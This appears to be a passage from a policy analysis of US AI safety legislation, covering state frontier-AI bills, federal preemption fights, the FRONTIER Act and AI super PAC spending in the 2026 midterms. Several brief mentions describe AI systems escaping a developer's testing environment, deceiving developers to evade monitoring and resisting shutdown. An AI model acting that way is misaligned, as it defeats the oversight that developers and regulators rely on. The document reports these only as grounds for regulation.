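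| California SB 53 (2025) | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Anthropic in favour | SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement | The same governor signed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic harm | Trade groups against | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and larger fines | Democratic governor signed a rewritten version |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk and a national standard | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; TechNet against the audits | An earlier start date | Passed 52–5 and 110–0; Democratic governor signed it |
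| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Children's safety | TechNet against | Mandatory audits and state safety standards | Passed committee 8–0; no final House vote |

SB 1047 failed because of a disagreement among Democrats. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in high-risk settings. The four triggers concern conflict between parties, so none of them explains the veto.

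Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill with votes from both parties, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes included dropping a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. In both states, the concessions won a Democratic governor's signature rather than Republican legislators' support.

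The Trump administration later presented these rules as a partisan issue. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that the administration defended its plan for a single federal standard by warning of "woke" laws such as the RAISE Act in Democratic states.

### How Illinois kept its audits

Illinois's bill went further than California's and New York's but still won Republican votes it did not need. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*) and 110 to 0 in the House (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*). Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted yes.

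SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year. Neither California nor New York law requires such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a year after most of the law.

John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, first objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The sponsors responded by specifying who could carry out an audit, what it had to cover and how to protect trade secrets. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the campaign group Secure AI had requested these and other changes. A week after his complaint, Curran joined a 13–0 committee vote to approve an amendment, according to the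 Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026).

Supporters framed the bill around severe technical risks. Secure AI's Scott Wisor told legislators that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor in the Senate, said the bill was "not about stopping innovation". Severe technical risks are the kind of new problem on which Jacobson and colleagues would expect cross-party agreement. Most of the campaign also avoided treating the developers as a corrupt elite, which made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to testify in favour of the bill.

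OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would help create a national standard for the most capable models. Large developers can support the law out of self-interest even though it exempts small rivals, because they benefit when several states impose similar duties. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, complained that the audits departed from a plan for three states to follow the same framework. He also feared that small firms building on large models could fall under the law as the technology and their revenues grew.

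Republicans in Illinois could not have defeated the bill, so voting yes may have been an easy way to win amendments and avoid opposing a popular cause. They may also have felt less pressure from Washington. Trump had earlier tried to discourage states from regulating AI, but Schweikert reported in May that he had recently floated an order on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials.

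### How Utah's bill lost its vote

Utah's HB 286 had many of the features that Jacobson and colleagues associate with agreement. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican legislature, it relied mainly on disclosure, and he presented it as a children's safety bill. He told a House committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January, with 2 members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

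Fiefia had already weakened the Utah bill by removing a mandatory third-party audit and a plan to create standards for safety protocols (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). He assured the committee that there would be "no government pre-approval" of AI models. TechNet still called the bill too prescriptive and objected in particular to combining children's safety with technical requirements for frontier models.

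Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the administration had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The White House then sent the legislature its memo calling the bill "unfixable", a party cue that no concession in the text could offset.

House leaders had put the bill on hold by 5 February, a week before the memo, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026). Deseret News' *Utah Legislature responds to Trump administration letter targeting state regulations* (2026) attributes the cancelled vote to unresolved questions about the bill. The memo therefore did not cause the first delay, although the private conversations might have. The memo probably does more to explain why the bill never came back. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes Melissa McKay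 of the Child First Policy Center, a local advocacy group, who thought the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill. The House never held a final vote, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill.

Republican leaders also gave their own reasons. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore told Deseret News that states should regulate the products consumers use, not the underlying technology. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing rules that touched on national security. Opponents, too, can move a bill into a policy area that favors them. Here, the objections moved the bill from children's safety, which Trump's own executive order had exempted from federal displacement of state laws, to national security, where a president's opinion carries more weight.

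Fiefia's other AI bill stayed within the limits that Cullimore described. It required chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners to remind children every hour that they were not talking to a human. The bill had cleared the House by late February, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (Cabrera, 2026). Utah Republicans could still unite around child safety, but a chatbot rule does little to reveal whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

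Supporters of HB 286 used some populist language before and after the memo. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt told the committee that the industry's only guiding principle was making money, and every member who voted supported the bill. After the memo, a group of bereaved parents accused "unelected officials in DC" of trying to kill the bill without engaging with its contents. Their letter did not revive it, but nothing suggests that populist framing had lost it Republican votes. The case is stronger evidence of party leaders' ability to override cross-party support than of populism's effects.

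Republicans continued to disagree over state AI regulation. Utah Governor Spencer Cox said states should lead on AI regulation, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In Florida, a bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the state Senate, but the Republican House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. In both states, a few leaders stopped a bill without making other Republicans vote against it. Carmines and Stimson looked for the start of party division in roll-call votes, but division over AI may not appear there when leaders keep bills off the floor.

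### Whether weaker laws bought agreement

Weakening a bill seems to help when the holdouts object to its contents. Idaho's bill won unanimous support after its bias requirement was removed, and the governors of California and New York signed bills after stricter duties were dropped. In Illinois, clearer rules for auditors addressed Curran's complaint without removing the audits. Fiefia dropped audits and still lost because the White House did not want a revised bill.

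The surviving audits are also weaker than they sound. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. None of the three state laws sets a shared testing standard or requires permission before release. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that all three leave enforcement to the state attorney general and give private citizens no right to sue. The passage of these laws is therefore weak evidence of whether Republicans would accept licensing or a power to halt a model.

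Defenders of a weak first law usually argue that legislators can tighten it once they have accepted the principle. Illinois did this with its hiring law, though it lost some Republican votes, and SB 315 added audits to a legislative model that California and New York had already adopted. Even a modest reporting requirement could produce evidence of incidents that makes the next bill easier to defend.

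States can also loosen their first AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado made the change before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

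Weak laws may become harder to strengthen if several states copy them, because developers can then argue, as Kudon did in Illinois, that an additional duty would disrupt a common standard. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that modest rules could become a "springboard" or "get locked in". Industry opposition has also become better organised since the early cases. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) describes three new political spending groups, two of them funded by Meta, that are expected to spend much of their money on state races and policy fights.

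Fiefia plans to reintroduce HB 286 next session, and Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. If Republican leaders let a stricter version reach the floor while the White House still opposes it, the administration's 2026 memo will look less decisive.

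## Congress: stopping preemption and drafting a federal testing law

Utah's legislative leaders stopped Fiefia's bill without a final vote, but opponents of preemption in Congress had to win one. Since 2025, an alliance ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon has twice helped keep Congress from overriding state AI laws. Progress toward passing a federal law has been slower. A small group of House members from both parties published a draft in June 2026, but it had not reached the House floor by early December.

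### How the moratorium fell

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the main budget bill of 2025, and the House passed it before most opponents had noticed the clause. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she would have voted no if she had known about the clause, which she called "a violation of state rights". Woolf also reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared it would undo a child protection law that her legislature had just passed. The legislature would not meet again for two years, so it could not have responded quickly.

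Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors told congressional leaders that they supported the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not give up their states' power to protect their citizens. On the left, Bernie Sanders, Senator Ed Markey and union leaders also opposed the moratorium.

Only some of these objections were populist. Bannon complained about letting "tech bros" go without regulation for a decade. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that Senator Chris Murphy later explained the vote by saying that "the rich and the powerful control the Trump White House". The governors made a conventional argument about states' powers, and Paxton made one about children. Those arguments let Republicans oppose the moratorium without attacking Trump or the companies, which probably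 helped persuade senators who would never have repeated Bannon's complaint.

Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, its supporters did not have to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so opponents needed every Democrat and at least four Republicans to pass an amendment removing it. Woolf reports that Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee nearly settled for a version she negotiated with Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the moratorium. That version would have lasted five years and exempted some laws.

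Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, recalls that at about one in the morning everyone realised the moratorium did not have the votes. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strip it from the bill, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1. That count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because with only one vote against, some who had wanted to keep the moratorium must have voted to remove it once they had lost.

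Populist pressure seems to have mattered most in killing the compromise. Mudde's account of populism would predict this, since it holds that populists see a concession to an elite they consider corrupt as a betrayal. Refusing to compromise was a good tactic here because every state law would stay in place without a deal. But people trying to pass a testing law usually need a deal to get any law at all.

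### The second attempt and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Republicans were already openly split. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whom he called a representative of Big Tech. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), supporters attached the second version to the annual defence bill, where it also failed.

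Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the funding in a federal broadband programme. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, adds that the order directed Sacks and another adviser to recommend a federal law that would preempt the states. Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected.

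In March 2026, the administration followed the order with a legislative framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued each time that neither the president nor an agency can override state law this way, and Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these measures is a statute. But states may still drop a law to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of federal money, and the coalition that won in the Senate could not prevent that.

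Some of its members did not object in principle to having one federal law. Blackburn later proposed the "Trump America AI Act", which would create one federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She said Trump had asked her to introduce it. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that all of Trump's coalition apart from Big Tech donors could support the bill. Few Democrats would want to vote for a law named after Trump that singles out conservatives for protection, so the wording that might unite Republicans would make it harder to get 60 votes in the Senate.

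### The industry's case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it across the country. If California regulates how that model is built, its rule also affects Texans, who can't vote in California. If several states do so, the developer may have to run different tests for the same danger and report the same incident under different definitions, which takes time its safety staff could spend looking for dangerous capabilities. A federal agency can also use classified information about weapons that a state office would struggle to get.

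On the panel that Keith describes, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave an example of conflicting laws. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He warned that services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

The number of state bills makes the problem look urgent. CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Republican representative Erin Houchin framed the issue as competition with China, saying the United States should not fall behind "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for an industry campaign group, asked Weigel whether people would rather have China control AI development.

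These are good arguments for common rules on training and testing, but weaker ones for a ten-year ban with nothing to replace the state laws. The count of bills covers all AI, while only California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, and those are fairly similar. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is also shaky. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. If preemption didn't speed up adoption, the saving would be about $39 billion.

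OpenAI has proposed a version of preemption that avoids the main objection to the moratorium. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's blueprint of 2 June 2026 for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Safety groups would still have to decide whether they could accept states losing the power to add to those laws.

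### Who left and who joined

Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. The draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but still let them regulate how people use the models.

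The draft also contained duties that safety advocates wanted, including published safety plans and outside audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But most of the response focused on the preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calling preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running ads against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the clause because he thought a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

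Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* used more populist language, calling the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, welcomed serious regulation but would not accept limits on states' power to protect workers. The House Democrats who co-chair a commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

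Opposition also came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned in a letter that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

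On 23 July, after seven weeks of feedback, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and the draft's four other supporters. The table compares the bill's main changes with the June draft and the revision Trahan outlined on 19 November.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build AI models, for three years | New state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
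| Main duties | Safety plans, audits every six months | Adds tiers by company size and faster incident reports | Adds disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models |
| Support | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House; two industry groups | The same six members, later joined by six more; Public Knowledge | Trahan |
| Opposed or absent | AFL-CIO, ARI, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Roy, Lieu | CCIA not among the endorsers | Obernolte has not signed on |

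Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, endorsed the July bill. In a statement copied by Capitol Releases, Trahan called the group's support critical to broadening the coalition. Nat Purser, another early critic, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong audits.

The sponsors won this support by changing the preemption terms, whereas some sponsors of state bills had weakened testing duties to win support. The federal bill kept outside assessment and shortened the general deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It did exempt some medium-sized developers from the strictest assessments, but the preemption changes addressed the critics' stated objections much more directly. Those changes may have disadvantaged state regulators, since the official summary gives no expiry date for the narrower ban.

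Houchin also cited an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week as a reason to pass the bill. Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors by mid-November, which with Obernolte makes 12 of the House's 435 members.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular tasks. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

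Above the threshold, a developer's duties depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it releases the model. It would also report serious incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year.
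- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously and report at least every six months.

The annual audit, like the one in Illinois, only checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the findings.

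A model is good enough under the legal test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Verifiers would have to consider how likely and how large the benefits and risks are.

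This test leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, which a widely used model's economic benefits could easily exceed. A verifier who gave extra weight to irreversible disasters might reject those odds. A populist critic could object that the benefits may go to the developer's shareholders while everyone bears the risk.

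The bill would only partly standardize testing. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments and license the verifiers, but each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, so two verifiers could test similar models differently. To keep verifiers independent, the Under Secretary would set conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke a verifier's licence if it failed to report a serious weakness. Those rules would have to be strict because each developer would choose and pay its own verifier.

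A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to think one had occurred. Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

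The power to halt has more safeguards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for up to 90 days. To renew a final order, the Secretary would need a new written finding that the danger was present or impending. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

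These safeguards address the distrust that surveys found in both parties. They also make this process the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not use another power to do so. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so one administration's appointees would both license the verifiers and decide whether to halt a model.

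### The November revision

Trahan's move to floor preemption is a large concession to the groups that objected in June, because a federal law could no longer weaken a strict state rule. It also removes much of what Obernolte wanted. His office had described the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan might advance her version without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers let AI largely build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). No full text was available by the end of November, so Obernolte may have been waiting to see it rather than refusing to join.

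The bill will also have to define "more protective." A state rule that gave developers 48 hours to report an incident would be stricter than the bill's 72-hour deadline. A state law that requires fewer audits but tougher tests is harder to rank. If courts have to decide such cases one by one, developers will face the uncertainty they wanted preemption to remove.

The June preemption clause still shaped the debate in December. On the panel that Keith describes, Fiefia criticised a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection would be weaker against a federal minimum standard, because Utah could still add stricter rules during those years.

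### Other federal bills and their supporters

Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed stricter testing than the FRONTIER Act would require. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to the Department of Energy before release. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, in which it could recommend licensing.

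Hawley has attacked AI as the project of a "rich and powerful elite" and has also written a detailed testing bill with a Democrat, so populist language evidently doesn't prevent a politician from drafting detailed legislation with the other party. He has also worked with Democrats on narrower measures, including his liability bill with Murphy and a bill with Mark Warner that would require large companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects jobs. These partnerships don't show that the testing bill could get 60 votes in the Senate.

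The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a narrower political base. Crowell & Moring lists Sanders, Casar and the progressive Democrat Ro Khanna as supporters. The bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models do some of this to a degree, so whether the bill would ban only future systems depends on how it combines these criteria.

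The cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November 2026, has a broader membership but no common bill. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it, and more than two dozen members had joined by 1 December. They plan to help write legislation and to advise Congress quickly after an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

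| Proposal or group | Cross-party support | Populist language |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Three Republicans and three Democrats at introduction; 12 members by November | Little; its sponsors stress safety, innovation and competition with China |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | One lead sponsor from each party | Hawley uses it about AI elsewhere |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Named supporters all on the left | Its sponsors use it about AI companies elsewhere |
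| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Two Democrats and one Republican lead it; more than two dozen members | Little; its stated aims are safety and American leadership |

The less populist efforts have attracted more members, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about framing. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes a pause on development, which most Republicans would probably oppose however it was framed.

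Other Democrats have offered competing plans. Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing, while Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down systems after certain catastrophic incidents. Obernolte and Trahan gave the corresponding powers to the Commerce Department. Many Democrats could therefore support testing and a power to halt systems but disagree about which agency should be in charge, like the hypothetical blocs described earlier that agreed on an opponent but not on an agency.

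### Explaining the delay

The record so far fits the prediction that populist framing helps coalitions block bills more than pass them. Opponents of preemption beat it in two bills, while Congress has not passed a testing law. But this difference has other possible explanations. One is that drafting a complicated law usually takes longer than removing one clause, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft was only six months old in December.

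Overlapping committee jurisdictions have slowed the legislation. The June draft would have been referred to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill, but they divided it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Most of that package dealt with less contentious subjects such as research, training and education, so populist anger probably didn't cause the delay.

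Disputes over committee jurisdiction may become a bigger problem in the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on one.

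The preemption dispute explains who supported each draft much better than turf does. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AFL-CIO all objected to preemption in June while accepting the need for regulation. Public Knowledge came to support the draft after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Trahan then narrowed it again, and Obernolte withheld his support. If populist hostility to developers had been the main obstacle, changing the clause should have made less difference.

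Populist framing may have made the dispute harder to settle, though. When Public Citizen presents the June draft as a victory for Big Tech, its supporters have less reason to examine what the developers conceded. At least one critic, Public Knowledge, endorsed the bill after the sponsors changed its terms. Because the terms had changed, the endorsement is not evidence that public pressure makes groups accept terms they previously refused.

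Presidential opposition matters because Trump can veto a bill. His support has been less decisive, since he favoured preemption but couldn't get it through Congress in late 2025. Earlier that year, Congress passed a narrower AI law, the Take It Down Act, against sexual deepfakes made without consent. It had wide bipartisan support and Melania Trump's endorsement. But almost nobody defends the harm it addresses, so it is a poor guide to whether Congress would agree on how to test frontier models.

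The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is better evidence that anger about AI need not prevent compromise. The bill would protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres and change federal permitting rules. On 9 November 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Voters' anger about their electricity bills may have helped it get past 60 votes, while the permitting changes could appeal to builders. The Senate still has to amend and pass the bill. If it becomes law, it will suggest that public anger can help enact a rule when the people who want the rule can also accept concessions to industry.

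The earlier left–right alliance on antitrust is less encouraging. In April 2025, Bannon called Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, one of the country's more important political figures. By November, she was helping lead New York mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani's transition, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) concluded that the alliance had collapsed.

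A shared dislike of Big Tech had hidden the allies' different aims. Many conservative lawmakers used antitrust mainly to pursue complaints about the suppression of conservative speech. After the companies settled cases with Trump and courted his administration, those lawmakers had less reason to support breaking them up. This resembles Laclau's account of how an authority can divide its opponents by meeting some of their demands. But antitrust also depended on the executive branch, because Trump's appointees decided how aggressively to enforce the law. The alliance could therefore fail on antitrust and still be able to defeat a preemption clause in Congress that same winter.

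These cases support the first half of the prediction better than the second. Populist pressure probably helped defeat the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, but it has not yet been the main obstacle to a federal testing law. Floor preemption may bring more Democrats and advocacy groups into the coalition, while giving Trump less of the single national standard he has asked for. A Democratic House could pass Trahan's version without Obernolte, but the bill would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign a law that leaves stricter state rules in place.

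## The 2026 elections as a test of two campaign strategies

The 2026 midterms cut the number of Republican senators from 53 to 44, but a testing law would still need some of their votes. Supporters of AI regulation campaigned in the election but disagreed about how to treat Republicans. One network of donors tried to elect allies in both parties, while two other groups attacked candidates close to the AI industry, most of them Republicans. All three worked through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

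### Allies in both parties, or a penalty for AI money

The Public First network wants binding rules on frontier developers and believes both parties have to take up the issue. It runs one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and another for Republicans (Defending Our Values). Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes co-founder Brad Carson, the president of ARI, promising "a coalition that puts the public interest first". A Republican who votes for a testing law risks attacks from both the industry and the White House, and Public First's money could help her withstand them.

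Much of the network's money comes from the AI developer Anthropic. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together belong to the camp that Gage calls AI Populists. They want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry, and do not try to elect Republican allies. Guardrails draws on teachers' unions and AI-industry employees. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups apply populist framing to campaign finance. "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," Guardrails told TechCrunch. If industry support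 loses a politician more votes than it gains her, she has reason to refuse it, whatever she thinks of AI.

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal law that regulates AI lightly and overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Like Public First, it has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Many of its advertisements did not mention AI, which makes sense because the industry is unpopular, so a vote for one of its candidates was not an endorsement of its policy.

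### Spending and results

According to the filings Gage used, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from the industry side and $44.4 million from supporters of regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 congressional races. The networks' own totals, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are higher, at over $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These totals probably include spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. All these figures are provisional because reports on the final weeks were not due until 3 December.

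| Network | What it tried to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Elect supporters of regulation in both parties | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates with ties to the AI industry | All their general-election targets lost |
| Leading the Future | Elect candidates open to one federal law | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races uncalled; it lost all three of its competitive general-election races |

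These win rates are weak evidence of which strategy worked, because each network chose its own races. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. By Sledge's count, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. But Public First's spending may also have helped,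 so his rise is weak evidence of a backlash.

Public First's results in November split by party. All the Democrats on Gage's list won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, a supporter of AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. Of the five Republicans on her list, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Guardrails and Tomorrow Together had ten targets between them, nine Republicans and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. The groups are often credited with defeating 11 out of 11 targets, but that count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups attacked him.

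### Separating the money from the swing

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and ended up with at least 259, with three seats missing from the totals published at the end of November. The election also left them with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A perfect record against Republicans is easier to achieve in a year like that. If each of the nine Republican targets had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all nine would have lost about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If each had an even chance, all nine would have lost about once in 500 elections. Both calculations treat the races as independent, but a national swing affects them all at once, so a clean sweep was more likely than either figure suggests.

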